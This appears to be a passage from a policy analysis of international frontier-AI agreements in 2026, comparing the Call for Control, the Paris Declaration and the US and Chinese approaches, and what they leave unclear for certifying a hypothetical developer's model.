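By September 2026, the idea of an international AI body had some official support. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, issued on September 21, asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed agreed capability thresholds. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, notes that this institution resembles a global body Anthropic had proposed.

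The Call also advocates mandatory testing of models before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It says governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation.

On the call's first day, the President of the Republic of Finland listed leaders or ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries on the list, which remains open, and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing.

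### The Paris Declaration

France, Britain and Japan signed the Paris Declaration, which came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9. The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Government.nl version adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but drops the Japanese company Sakana AI.

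| Country | Call for Control (September 2026) | Paris Declaration (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Finland, Norway, Netherlands, Bahrain | Signed | Signed |
| Britain, France, Japan | Not on the first lists | Signed |
| Germany, Australia, Singapore | Signed | Not listed |
| United States, China, India | Not on the first lists | Not listed |

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

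The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". The promise covers a model's whole life, and the same authorities are to oversee it, with help from independent evaluators. In legal usage, a competent authority is usually one with the power to deal with a matter. By that definition Tallis has at least four, because A, B, C and D can each claim power over some part of what it does. The text doesn't rank them, so read literally, it commits Tallis to obey them all, which is impossible if their orders conflict.

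Some of the other commitments would help a certifier. Developers promise to build ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments accept that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even when the harm crosses a border, which would matter to State E. But developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but none of the commitments that follow provides for it. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, Stanciuc reports, and it contains no shared limits on risk.

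So a government could sign both texts without knowing whether it should certify Tallis's model, what tests the model had to pass, or whether it had to accept another signatory's decision. The Call at least proposes a body that might answer these questions, while the declaration mentions only "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reports of incidents.

### The American and Chinese alternatives

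Neither the United States nor China appears to have proposed a competing plan for certifying models. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said his government would monitor AI through the Department of Justice.

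His administration does sign agreements on narrower subjects. In November the United States and nine other countries, including Britain, India, Japan and Singapore, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes it as an effort against the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology. The declaration fits the American habit of controlling who gets AI, and its signatories include several governments that a certification agreement would need.

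China has built its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on July 16. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The founding agreement has the broad aims of promoting cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua mentions no power to test models or certify regulators.

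The organization could acquire such a power later. The world might then have two certifiers of states, one for each bloc. If each bloc refused the other's products, Kazakhstan would be in an awkward position, because it helped found the Shanghai organization and also signed the Call for Control. China may prefer international oversight within the UN, which The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says it does not oppose.

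Macron told the General Assembly that each region should be able to examine for itself the AI systems it uses, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That would suit a joint assessment better than a lead authority or any single certifier, because every region would keep its own testers and verdict.

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, also agreed after a September summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. On November 20, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If American testers found that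 a Chinese model gave serious help with a pathogen, they could now have an official way to warn Beijing, but nothing announced so far would oblige Beijing to test or withdraw the model.
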